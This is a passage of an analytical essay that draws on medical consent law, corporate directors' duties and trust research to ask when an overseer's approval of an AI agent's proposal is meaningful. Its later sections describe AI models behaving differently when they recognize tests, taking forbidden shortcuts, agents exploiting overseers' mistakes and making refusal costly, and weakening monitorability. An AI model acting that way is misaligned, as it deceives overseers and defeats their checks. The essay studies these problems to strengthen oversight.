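In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court noted that a patient can decide not to hear about the risks of treatment, much as she can ignore the leaflet that comes with her medicine, and that a doctor need not discuss them with someone who clearly prefers not to. Someone who holds that consent always requires understanding could answer that such a patient has not validly consented. The surgeon would then have to explain the risks against her wishes or refuse to treat her, and it would be odd to justify either by her right to decide.

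A better answer is that the patient does understand what she is consenting to, which is to let the surgeon decide. She knows that there is a choice to make, that surgery has risks, that she could hear about them if she wanted to, and that the surgeon will choose for her. On this view, consent still requires understanding, but she only has to understand this arrangement, not the operation. Whether the arrangement is wise depends on whether the surgeon deserves her trust.

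The patient's waiver must also have limits. If she expects a few stitches and the surgeon amputates her leg, she can fairly say she never agreed to that. Like Llewellyn's blanket assent, her waiver seems to cover roughly what a person in her situation would expect. She therefore needs some idea of how serious the matter is, even if she wants no details.

A patient who asks no questions has not waived her right to be informed. In Canterbury v. Spence, the D.C. Circuit held that a doctor's duty to disclose does not depend on the patient asking, because she may be confused, frightened, overawed or ashamed, and may not know which questions matter. Canterbury had not objected to his operation or asked what it involved. By the same reasoning, a manager who has closed the details on her last 50 approval requests has not told the agent that she wants no details on the next one. If she wants to waive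 them, she should say so herself, for a kind of decision whose stakes she knows, and be able to change her mind later. Clicking a "don't show this again" button is poor evidence of such a waiver, particularly when the agent decides where to put the button.

She could sensibly say "do what you think best" about the order the pumps start in, but if she says it about the choice between fewer by-products and less lead, she hands over the part of the decision the town needed her to make.

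### Where the comparison with patients fails

The agent that asks for permission also supplies the information the manager uses to decide. Medicine has some of the same problem, since a surgeon who explains an operation often wants to perform it. But many other doctors know the risks of a common operation. A patient can get a second opinion, and experts can testify in court about what her doctor should have told her, as they did for both sides in *Montgomery*. In research, an ethics committee usually reviews the information before any participant sees it. The waterworks agent may have written the only analysis of this switch in this town, and it also chose which risks and alternatives to present and how to word them. If it left something out, perhaps nobody would know enough to complain. A duty to disclose material facts would be more useful if someone else, such as the laboratory or an outside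 engineer, listed the risks that the agent had to address.

The other difference is that a patient decides about her own body. *Canterbury* and *Scott* both start from her right to do so, which explains why she may refuse treatment for any reason, including a bad one, and why the Oklahoma court wanted to know what this patient would have chosen, sensibly or not. The manager has no such right over the town's water. If she dislikes the smell of ammonia, that is no reason for the town to keep chlorine, and the agent would have no duty to cater to it. Which facts are material to her decision should depend mostly on what matters to the residents, including things she would never have thought of.

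This difference weakens the case for waiver most. A patient who declines to hear about a risk accepts it for herself, but if the manager declines to hear about the lead, other people will drink it without having waived anything. Company directors are more like the manager, since they approve deals with other people's money and often on other people's advice.

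## The duty of company directors to be informed

A company's board of directors makes the final decision on its largest questions, such as whether to sell the business. But directors may meet only a few times a year, while the managers who bring them proposals run the company every day and nearly always know more about it. Managers therefore often have much of the real authority, as at the waterworks, even though the board has the formal authority. Directors also decide on behalf of shareholders, who bear most of the losses from their mistakes. Courts have therefore had to work out how much directors must know before they approve a proposal, without expecting each of them to master finance, law and engineering.

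### The business judgment rule

Much of the American law on this duty comes from Delaware, where many large companies incorporate. Under its *business judgment rule*, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the person suing them overcomes that presumption, the court will not consider whether the decision was wise. Courts in other states are similarly lenient. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, a teaching text, mentions a New York court that cleared the directors of American Express after they passed up a tax benefit worth about $80 million in today's money for no convincing benefit.

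The rule exists because companies have to take risks, and some turn out badly. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that sensible shareholders would not want directors to fear that a court might later treat an unlucky decision as careless.

To keep the protection, directors must consider all the material information reasonably available to them. They lose the presumption if they were grossly negligent about this, which means departing drastically from what a careful person in their position would do. The requirement makes sense because a court can defer to the directors' judgment only if they exercised it. In *Kaplan v. Centex*, an earlier Delaware case, the court held that the rule applies only if informed directors "did in fact make a business judgment". This is similar to the requirement that an authorization express the overseer's own decision.

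### A company sold in two hours

On Saturday, September 20, 1980, the directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, met at noon on a day's notice, most of them without knowing why. In a 20-minute talk, Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive, told them that the takeover specialist Jay Pritzker was offering $55 a share for the company, about $690 million in total, and wanted an answer by Sunday evening. The shares had been trading at around $38. After about two hours, the directors agreed. Copies of the merger agreement had arrived too late for the directors to study. Van Gorkom signed it that evening at a party he was hosting for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, and neither he nor any other director had read it.

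Shareholders sued, and in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) three of the five judges of the Delaware Supreme Court found that the directors had been grossly negligent.

The directors had not known where the $55 price came from. Van Gorkom himself had suggested it to Pritzker. He had chosen it because a buyer who borrowed most of the money could repay most of the loan within five years, largely out of Trans Union's earnings. That calculation shows what a buyer can afford, which may be quite different from what the company is worth.

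Donald Romans, the chief financial officer, told the board that $55 was "in the range of a fair price", though at the beginning of the range. But he had only studied whether a buyer could finance buying the company. No director asked him what the study was for, why he put $55 at the bottom of the range, or whether his department could value the company before the offer expired. An hour before the board met, Romans had told Van Gorkom and other senior managers that the price was too low. The directors could probably have learned all this by asking him a few questions.

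The claim that the town's lead pipes "passed a corrosion test" could mislead the waterworks manager in the same way. The test may have measured how quickly the pipes get thinner, not how much lead they release into the water. The claim would then be true but would give no reason to approve the switch, and she could find that out by asking what the test was for.

The directors pointed out that $55 was far above the market price. The court replied that the directors themselves believed the market undervalued the company. They said that other buyers had been free to make better offers, but the agreement barred Trans Union from seeking any. They also said that a lawyer had told them they needed no outside valuation. The court agreed that the law did not require one, and added that a company's own managers are often better placed than outsiders to value it. But the directors still needed sound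 information about the company's value from some source, and they had none.

Van Gorkom had also told the board the "real decision" was whether to let the shareholders decide. The shareholders later approved the sale by a large majority, but this did not excuse the directors, because nobody had properly told the shareholders how Van Gorkom arrived at $55 or that the board had never valued the company. A manager who approves the switch because the town council can always object would be making a similar mistake, especially if the council assumes she has checked it.

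### Critics and the legislature

The court never found that $55 was too low. An investment bank later drew up a list of more than 150 possible buyers, and none of them made a better firm offer, so the directors may have made the right decision. But they had asked so few questions that they might well have approved $50, which Pritzker had said he would have preferred. Shareholders could therefore learn hardly anything about the price from the directors' approval.

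Justice McNeilly, one of the two dissenters, thought the majority had ignored what the directors already knew. The five inside directors had worked for Trans Union for a combined 116 years, and the five outside directors had a combined 78 years as chief executives. In the previous few months, the board had reviewed a five-year forecast and a long consultants' study of the company's divisions. The objection is reasonable because an overseer can be well informed before a proposal arrives. A manager who has run the same water plant for 20 years does not need the agent to explain how the plant works. But neither document included a valuation of Trans Union, and nobody mentioned either at the meeting.

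The law professor Stephen Bainbridge, quoted in Delaware Litigation, calls the case arguably the most important corporate law decision of the 20th century. After the decision, the price of directors' liability insurance shot up, and the law review article *Cooking Caremark?* describes fears that companies would struggle to find directors. In 1986 Delaware's legislature responded with section 102(b)(7) of its corporation law, which lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty. Such provisions are now standard. The legislature extended a narrower version to senior officers in August 2022, according to the National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)*. Open Casebook's editor doubts that a Delaware court would hold directors liable on the same facts today, even without such a provision.

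Delaware still expects directors to inform themselves but rarely holds them liable when they don't. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* describes the general pattern: the standard courts use to review directors is always more forgiving than the standard of conduct directors are supposed to meet. For someone who oversees an AI agent, the standard of conduct is the better guide. The main reason for leniency also applies less well to her. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies and often want directors to take risks, but a resident has only one water supply and probably does not want the manager to take risks with it.

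### Relying on experts

Under section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a director is "fully protected" when relying in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection also covers reports from other people selected with reasonable care on the company's behalf, if the director reasonably believes the matter is within their expertise. This is a legal form of justified trust, because the director may act on a conclusion she can't reach or check herself if she has good reasons to trust its source.

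The Trans Union directors claimed this protection, but the court said that a report must be relevant to the decision and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". Van Gorkom's talk did not count as a report because he did not know the main terms of the agreement he was describing. Romans's remarks did not count because his study was about something else.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000) sets out how a shareholder can defeat a claim of reliance. In 1995 the board of the Walt Disney Company hired Michael Ovitz as president. Graef Crystal, an expert on executive pay, advised the board. Ovitz left after little more than a year with a severance package worth about $130 million. Crystal later admitted that nobody had calculated the cost of letting Ovitz go early, and said he wished they had. The court held that an expert's regrets do not show that the directors were wrong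 to rely on him. To get past section 141(e), the shareholders would have to allege specific facts of a kind the court listed. The table adds an example of each kind from the waterworks, where the manager has asked an engineer for advice.

| What the shareholders could show | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|
| The directors did not actually rely on the expert | The manager decided before she opened the engineer's report |
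| They did not rely in good faith | She knew the engineer had been told to support the switch |
| They had no reasonable belief that the matter was within the expert's competence | She asked a pump specialist about corrosion |
| They were at fault for a careless choice of expert | She hired the first person the agent suggested |
| They overlooked something so obvious that this was grossly negligent, whatever the expert said | Nobody asked about lead in a town with lead pipes |
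| The decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud | The switch benefited only the company selling the ammonia |

The court let the shareholders rewrite their complaint, and the case went to trial. After 37 days of hearings, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that the directors had not breached their duties. According to Uebler (2020), the Court of Chancery also limits the protection to claims of carelessness against directors with no personal interest in the decision, though this is not obvious from the statute's wording. A manager whose bonus depended on reducing by-products could not rely on an expert so easily.

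German law requires more of directors who rely on advice. *Rechtsprechungsreport zur Organhaftung 2010 2011* (2012), a review of German cases on directors' liability, discusses the Federal Court of Justice's ISION judgment of September 20, 2011, which set standards for how boards decide legal questions. Directors who lack the necessary legal knowledge must consult an independent adviser qualified in the area, give that adviser a full account of the facts and the relevant documents, and check for themselves whether the advice is plausible.

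A plausibility check requires much less than a second legal opinion. The director checks whether the adviser had all the necessary information, took it into account and answered the obvious questions without contradicting himself, which she can do without being a lawyer. If the manager's engineer writes that the switch is safe "assuming the pipes are copper", and she knows that her town's pipes are not, she can see that the advice does not apply without knowing any chemistry.

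### Accounts that directors have to read

Australian law limits how far directors can rely on others. In 2007 the directors of Centro, a group that owned shopping centres, approved annual accounts that listed about $1.5 billion of one company's short-term debts as long-term and left out guarantees of about US$1.75 billion that the company had given after the end of the financial year. The accounts of a related company misclassified another $500 million. The directors had relied on the company's staff and auditors. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia found that all of them had breached their duties because they had not read the accounts carefully enough to understand them. The judge described them as intelligent, experienced and conscientious, and nobody suggested that they had been dishonest.

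The judge accepted that directors can delegate the preparation of accounts and cannot know everything. But Australian law required these directors to state their own opinion of the accounts, and he held that nobody could form that opinion for them. They could also have caught the error, because they knew about the debts, or should have, and needed only the basic accounting concept that a "current" liability is one due within 12 months. JWS's *The Centro decision* summarizes the finding that each director would have noticed that large short-term debts were missing if they had compared the accounts with what they knew about the business.

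The directors also argued that the information about the debts had been lost in a very large pack of board papers. Clayton Utz's *What does the Centro case mean for directors?* reports the court's answer that a board controls what it receives, and can ask for less material or take longer to read it. Complexity and volume might excuse a failure to understand less important documents, but not the financial statements. The article adds that the errors were not buried in the notes to the accounts.

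*Brehm* and *Healey* reached opposite results partly because Delaware and Australia have different rules. The Disney directors in *Brehm* were not liable after relying on an expert who had overlooked a cost, while the Centro directors in *Healey* were liable after relying on experts who had misclassified debts. Delaware requires gross negligence for liability, and according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018), it does not require directors to make an independent inquiry into an expert's report. Australia does require that inquiry.

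The decisions are still fairly consistent about what a person may leave to others. In *Healey*, the directors had to approve the document personally, and an attentive reader with their knowledge could have seen what was wrong with it. The German judgment, by contrast, covers questions that directors lack the training to answer, and it lets them take the answer from someone else once they have checked that it is plausible. Even *Brehm* has an exception for something too obvious to overlook. The manager may therefore rely on others for corrosion chemistry, but not for noticing that the test left out a street where she knows the pipes are oldest.

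### Whether an AI counts as an expert

If a board asks an AI model whether a price is fair and acts on the answer, section 141(e) probably does not protect the directors directly. Apart from the company's records, it covers reports from officers, employees, committees and "any other person" with the right expertise. "Person" presumably includes firms such as banks and appraisers, because the same section uses "natural person" where it requires directors to be human beings, but an AI model is neither a human being nor a firm.

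An AI's work could still reach the board in a form that the section covers. An officer could study the analysis and present it as her own report, but if she didn't understand it, she would be in much the same position as Van Gorkom when he described an agreement he had not read. Readings that an AI system logs, such as daily chlorine levels, look like ordinary company records, but a prediction about lead probably does not. A consulting firm could use an AI model and issue the results under its own name. The directors would then be relying on the firm, and would need to reasonably believe that it is competent in the subject, not just in software.

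A board can still use AI. A good AI analysis may be part of the material information available to the directors, and in future they might even be careless not to ask for one. But they would have to defend their reliance on it under the general duty to be informed, without the special protection given to directors who rely on experts.

Under the German conditions, the waterworks agent can't be the independent adviser on its own proposal, however much it knows about corrosion, and neither can another copy of the same model. A model from a different developer might be more useful, and so might a human engineer who has seen the original laboratory results as well as the agent's account of them.

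There may also be a good reason for the law to treat human advisers differently. In Delaware, a company's officers owe it the same duties of care and loyalty as its directors, and an outside engineer can be sued or lose her license. An AI agent has no such duties and nothing of its own to lose. But if an AI model is demonstrably more accurate than the available engineers, it would be odd to protect only the directors who follow the engineers. A legislature could extend the protection to directors who rely on AI systems that the company has selected with reasonable care, which would have to include checking how well they perform on the kind of question at hand.

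### What the manager would have to do

Together, these cases suggest a standard that the waterworks manager could meet in a few days. She would read and understand the approval request itself, as the Centro directors should have read their accounts. The request would have to be much shorter than 400 pages, and she is entitled to send it back until it is. She would compare it with what she already knows about the town and ask how the agent arrived at its most important claims, including what the corrosion test measured and exactly what the town can reverse within 48 hours.

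For the chemistry, she would consult an engineer whom the agent had not chosen, give him the full analysis and the laboratory data, and check that his answer applies to the town's pipes. If the agent asked for a decision by Friday, she would find out who had set the deadline and what would happen if she missed it. Pritzker's deadline did not excuse the Trans Union directors, since the company faced no emergency. She would still make the choice between fewer by-products and less lead herself.

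This standard is weak because courts judge it by the procedure directors followed. In *Brehm*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that due care in making decisions is "process due care only". According to the State of Delaware, its courts generally consider how much time the directors had, what they reviewed, how critically they reviewed it and whether they sought expert advice. Directors who have already made up their minds can arrange most of this by commissioning a valuation, holding several meetings and recording some searching questions in the minutes.

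Trans Union's directors later tried something similar by sending shareholders documents whose "artful drafting", in the court's words, gave the impression that the board knew what the company was worth. The court could tell that this impression was false partly because most of the directors had testified under oath about what happened at the meeting.

An AI agent can draft the manager's questions, the answers and a summary of her reasons in less than a minute, so such a record takes much less work to produce. She might ask every question sincerely and still approve the switch whatever the answers were, and her file would look the same as that of a manager who had been ready to refuse. Planting a flaw, such as a made-up report attributed to the engineer saying that the test was unsuitable, could help the town distinguish between the two managers.

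## Approving on trust in the agent

A Delaware director may act on an expert's conclusion that she can't check, provided she has good reasons to trust the expert. The waterworks manager could likewise approve the switch to chloramine without reading the 400 pages, because her agent has nearly always been right before. This works only if the agent's record is good evidence about this proposal, and if approving it because of that record is still her own decision.

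### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbors could use him as a clock. If he had slept in, he might have disappointed them but would not have betrayed them, because they were only relying on his habits. On Baier's account, people who trust someone rely on that person's good will and accept that the person could harm them.

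People rely on a chlorine pump without trusting it in this sense. Whether anyone can trust an AI agent depends on whether it has anything like good will, which philosophers dispute. The manager does not need to settle that question, because calibrated trust requires only reliance. She may still trust the company that built the agent, and the company could betray her.

O'Neill argues in *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018) that people should try to trust those who are trustworthy and distrust those who aren't, rather than simply trust more, since trusting a swindler can harm them. To do this, they need evidence of whether the other party is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand.

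A person's trust in an agent is poor evidence that it will decide as they would. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, had 12 people in the UK help design AI agents to represent their preferences about home energy. Each person answered a survey, corrected the agent's description of them in an interview and tried the agent out. Most came to think that their agents represented them well, and some felt that the agents expressed their preferences better than they could themselves. Fell then gave the people and their agents the same scenarios, on subjects such as charging electric cars, and their answers matched only some of the time. The agents were also more decisive than the people and much more alike.

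Fell calls this kind of participation an "overtrust engine". The study had 12 participants, so its result is only suggestive, but a manager who has spent months correcting her agent's drafts could easily come to trust the agent for the same bad reason.

### Believing without the evidence

Good reasons for trust can still take the place of evidence. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have collected and analyzed all the data alone, so if knowing the result required having all the evidence personally, nobody would know it. Hardwig concludes that if someone has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, she has good reasons to believe the claim too. Sometimes it is even irrational for her to insist on thinking it through herself. A manager who reads about corrosion for a weekend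 and then overrules a competent engineer is more likely to be wrong than one who defers.

In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig adds that an expert's word is reliable only if the expert is truthful, competent, conscientious and good at judging the limits of his knowledge. A record of correct results is good evidence that the waterworks agent is competent, but weaker evidence that it is truthful if it has never had anything to gain from a false report.

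However, Hardwig's argument is about belief, and the agent is asking for permission. The manager may be entitled to believe that the pipes are safe, but her belief doesn't give the agent the right to add ammonia. A patient can likewise believe everything her surgeon tells her and still not want the operation. Acting on a belief can also do harm that holding it doesn't. It may be reasonable to believe something that is 95 percent likely but reckless to risk the town's water supply on it.

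### How reliable is reliable enough

How reliable the agent has to be depends on what is at stake. Suppose approving a good action gains the town B, approving a bad one loses it L, and refusing changes nothing. If the chance that the action is bad is p, approving it unchecked is worth on average

(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is more than refusing is worth only if

p < B / (B + L)

If the switch would benefit the town by 10 and a lead problem would harm it by 1,000, the limit is 10/1,010, or about 1 percent, so an agent that is right 98 percent of the time is not reliable enough.

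A record of about 300 comparable cases without a failure can support a claim that an agent's failure rate is below 1 percent. With a single failure, the record needs about 480 cases. If the agent fails with probability p each time, the chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which this chance is 5 percent, which is roughly 3/n (the *rule of three*). Setting 3/n to 1 percent gives the 300 cases.

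The rule of three is cautious by design. Someone who starts by assuming that every possible failure rate is equally likely would put the chance of failure in the next case at 1/(n + 2) after n clean cases, which falls to the 1 percent limit after about 100. She could need fewer if she had other grounds for confidence, such as a good record in similar towns. Ten clean cases would be far too few on either calculation.

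The formula assumes that refusing costs nothing. If refusing would cost the town R, the limit becomes (B + R) / (B + L). Suppose the agent has let the chlorine run down, so refusing would cost the town 500. The manager should then approve the switch even if there is up to a 50 percent chance that it is bad. The agent is no more trustworthy than before, but it has raised the limit 50-fold by making refusal expensive.

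If the manager can check the proposal at a cost of c, and the check would catch any bad action, she should skip it only if p is below c/L. With a check that costs 1, the limit is 0.1 percent, and she would need about 3,000 clean cases to support a p that low. A record that justifies approval when no check is possible may therefore be far from sufficient when a low-cost check is available.

### Measuring whether trust is calibrated

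In *Trust in Automation* (2004), the engineers John Lee and Katrina See describe two properties that trust should have besides calibration. Trust has good resolution if differences in the system's ability produce matching differences in trust, and it is specific if it follows the system's ability in a particular part or at a particular time. If a manager trusts the agent equally on pump schedules and on corrosion when it is better at one than the other, her trust has poor resolution, even if it is about right on average.

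Researchers can measure this by varying a system's accuracy and recording how often people follow its advice. They can also compare how often people accept its wrong advice with how often they reject its correct advice. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians often make both mistakes, dismissing correct suggestions that conflict with their first impression and accepting wrong ones that agree with it. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites earlier research in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33 to 48 percent of cases.

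A randomized trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested whether physicians notice when an AI gets worse. Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered in steps from 90 percent to 60, 50 and 0. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 percent to about 58 percent. Six mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and 18 said so when asked directly.

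The physicians' reliance only partly followed the AI's accuracy. At the start, the AI was right 90 percent of the time and the physicians 81 percent, so they must have agreed with it in at least 71 percent of cases. By the end the AI was always wrong, so every correct answer they gave differed from its answer, and they must have agreed with it less than half the time. This drop in agreement doesn't show that they had come to trust it less. A physician who also listens to the heart will agree less often with an AI that is wrong more often, even if her opinion of the AI never changes. Since so few physicians mentioned a problem, many probably overruled individual answers without concluding that the system had failed.

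The waterworks manager would be worse off, because she has no equivalent of listening to the heart. She can't tell from the 400 pages that the corrosion chemistry is wrong, so if she also doesn't notice that the agent has become less reliable, she will have no reason to refuse.

Asking the physicians to form their own view first, a technique called cognitive forcing, did not help. In the last stage, those who did so were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Neely notes that this was a laboratory task on one skill, that 38 percent of the physicians were still in training, and that most real failures are less abrupt. A slower decline might be even harder to notice. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in the last stage, which may have confused people regardless of the AI.

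### When a good record misleads

The rule of three assumes that the cases in the record resemble the next one and that someone knows how each of them turned out. Neither assumption is safe at the waterworks. The agent may propose a pump schedule every day and collect 300 cases in ten months, but the town may change its disinfectant only once in a generation. Pooling the records of 300 towns that use the same agent would help somewhat. But if the agent misunderstands a type of pipe that only a few towns have, good results in the other towns are no evidence about how it handles that pipe.

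Outcomes can also take a long time to appear. Washington's lead samples did not exceed the federal action level until more than a year and a half after its switch, so a record of successful switches compiled in 2001 might have included Washington's.

When a new version of a model replaces an old one, it is unclear how much of the old version's record still counts. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier Claude models as one of several grounds for thinking that serious hidden misalignment is unlikely in its newer ones, but lists among its argument's limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity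 tests. Calibrated trust should change with evidence in this way, though here the company was revising its trust in its own product.

A town that lacks a long record of an agent's work can test it on 300 simulated proposals in an afternoon, but AI models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Investigators with tools for reading the model's internal states found that it treated the situation as a test, and let that shape a substantive choice, in 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated behavioral audit. The figure for three earlier models was 32 to 36 percent.

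Asking the agent whether it thinks it is being tested is unlikely to work. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes tests of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The model correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, offers one measurement. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57 and 53 percent). This is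 a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

Other evidence supports this. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by the head of Apollo Research (Hobbhahn, 2025), describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behavior and adding such awareness reduced it. Anthropic found a modest effect of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6 (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*). But Anthropic noted that the model might also use the thought "this could be a test" to spot misuse in real life, so suppressing the thought could make the model look worse than it is.

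If an agent misbehaved five times as often in real work as in tests, roughly the difference that peralice measured, 300 clean tests would support a failure rate of about 5 percent in real work instead of 1 percent. The town would do better to use the agent's real proposals and have the laboratory check a random sample of the outcomes without telling the agent which ones. It could also have software monitor the agent as it works. But in a UK AI Security Institute report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

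A record can also be worthless because it measures the wrong thing. Suppose the agent's developer trained it to get proposals approved, and the town judges the agent by the share of its proposals that the manager approved. A 99 percent approval rate would then show that the agent is good at getting her to say yes. She might find this record reassuring and approve proposals more readily because of it.

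### Relaxing approvals as an agent proves itself

Many developers and regulators now favor *graduated autonomy*, in which an agent needs approval less often as it proves reliable. An organization may start by approving each action, then review actions in batches, and later only watch for anomalies. It usually still approves individual actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent. Ordinary users seem to find the idea natural. All of Fell's participants initially wanted an agent that would advise them and act only with explicit permission, but some thought it could earn more independence.

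This fits the threshold well, because high-stakes and irreversible actions have a large L and are usually too rare to build up a record. The waterworks agent could therefore come to be trusted to set pump schedules but not to change the disinfectant.

But once the manager stops looking at pump schedules, she stops collecting evidence about them. Someone has to keep checking a sample, and the town has to be willing to require approval again, for instance when the developer replaces the model.

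In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), AI safety researcher Josh Clymer discusses when an AI company should let AI agents take over safety research from people. He considers a case where agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day. A person who still presses the "approve" button is then a rubber stamp, so the company may have handed over control without deciding to.

Clymer argues that handing a task over to AI agents is safer than continued human oversight if two conditions hold. The capability condition requires the agents to be better than the people they replace at everything the task involves. A company might test this by leaving a year's safety research out of an agent's training and seeing whether the agent can rediscover it. The trust condition requires the agents to be about as safe as they appear and to stay at least as safe as those people until the task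 is done.

He expects the trust condition to be harder to verify. A company might have evidence that its agents are not faking good behavior, or it might have them watch one another so that no single agent could misbehave unnoticed. People might sample the agents' earlier research and conclude that more human work would add little. The company could also reward agents for exposing one another's misconduct.

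Clymer's standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because the agents only have to be safer than the people they would replace. Anthropic's testers approved 86 percent of clearly dangerous commands. If the manager reviews corrosion studies that poorly, the town would lose little protection by dropping the review.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a basic objection in the comments on Clymer's essay. Developers can train a system to solve problems when they can verify the solutions. But if people can't tell good arguments about safety from bad ones, training an AI on their judgments will teach it to exploit their mistakes. He imagined an organization that wants an AI to say honestly whether its forecasts are groundless, but whose judges keep giving prizes to essays that reassure them.

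Clymer first answered with a scheme in which AI copies of trusted researchers would build slightly more capable successors in many small steps, checking each one for deception. When commenters doubted that this would work, he said he actually expected developers to train agents mainly on tasks with known answers. Another commenter replied that this relies on good performance carrying over from questions people can check to questions they can't. The waterworks agent has the same problem. Its daily forecasts of water demand are easy to score, but a high score is only indirect evidence that it is right about lead in five years' time.

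*Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when AI systems could seriously harm them and they count on the systems not to. They hand over decisions when the systems decide for themselves, or when a person is formally in charge but does whatever the AI recommends. Someone can be confident that an AI will obey her orders and not lie to her, yet still not want it to decide everything. Clymer's conditions are about safety, so even an agent that met both might have no right to choose between fewer by-products and less lead.

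### Whether a yes given on trust is the overseer's own

There is a good case that the manager authorizes the switch when she approves it on trust. She knows the agent's record, has compared it with the possible loss, and could refuse, as she would if the agent's last three proposals had gone wrong. Everyone who makes complicated decisions relies on others in this way. The council relies on the manager, she relies on the laboratory, and the laboratory relies on the makers of its instruments. If relying on someone made a decision less one's own, hardly any official would authorize anything. A patient who tells her surgeon to do what he thinks best also seems to make her own decision.

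The best argument against approving on trust is that the manager has decided to rely on the agent, and would have said yes just as readily if it had proposed keeping chlorine. In effect, the agent made the decision and she ratified it. She is as likely to approve this agent's bad proposals as its good ones, a likelihood ratio of 1, so her approval adds no evidence beyond the agent's record.

The agent's record also can't help her with the value trade-off. Past results can show whether its pump schedules saved energy, but they can't show how the town should weigh lead against by-products, so if she trusts the agent on that too, she has no record to base that trust on.

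Baier also argues that a relationship of trust is unhealthy if one side relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew about this reliance. Suppose the agent's proposals are approved mainly because the manager doesn't read them, and she would start reading them if she learned that the agent was counting on this. The relationship would then be unhealthy by Baier's standard, however accurate the agent had been.

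The case against seems right about the manager's click on Wednesday, but she may have made a real decision earlier, when she concluded that the agent was reliable enough. She could make that decision openly by giving the agent standing permission to set pump schedules within certain limits, for as long as the model stays the same and the sampled results stay good. She would then be deciding whether the agent is reliable, and she could weigh the evidence for that without knowing how to schedule pumps. Once she had given that permission, approving each schedule as well would add nothing.

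She can't do this for the switch to chloramine, because the agent has never changed a disinfectant. But she can have someone other than the agent check the claims about the corrosion test and the 48-hour rollback, which the proposal depends on heavily.

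## Checking a few decisive claims

Having someone check the corrosion test and the rollback helps the manager only if checking takes much less work than the original analysis, as it often does. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can confirm a finished one in a minute or two. Computer scientists have results on how much easier checking can be than solving, and on how much a checker can learn about work she could not have done herself.

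### Testing a calculation without redoing it

Suppose a computer multiplies two large square tables of numbers (matrices), A and B, and reports the product as C. Redoing the work by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications for tables with n rows, or a billion if n is 1,000. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper test. The checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares

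A × (B × r) with C × r

If C is correct, the two results always match, so a mismatch proves that C is wrong. The three products take n² multiplications each, or 3 million in all for n = 1,000.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The correct product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the computer returns (4, 4) and (10, 9). With r = (1, 1), the left side is (8, 18) and the right side is (8, 19), so the error shows. With r = (1, 0), both sides are (4, 10), because the column containing the wrong number is multiplied by zero.

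A single round misses an error at most half the time, however large the tables are. If an entry in C is wrong, the number in r that multiplies it can be 0 or 1. With the other numbers in r fixed, switching between these two values changes the mismatch in that entry's row, so at most one of them can make the mismatch zero. Ten independent rounds therefore miss an error at most once in 1,024 times and need only 30 million multiplications.

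The checker doesn't have to know how the computer arrived at C or whether it is usually right. But she must keep r secret until she has C, because someone who knew r in advance could construct a wrong answer that passes.

### Interactive proofs and ordinary reports

In an *interactive proof*, a stronger party, the prover, tries to convince a weaker party, the verifier, that a claim is true, and the verifier may ask random questions. A good procedure needs two properties:

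- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with a high probability, c.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, no prover, however clever, convinces the verifier with more than a low probability, s.

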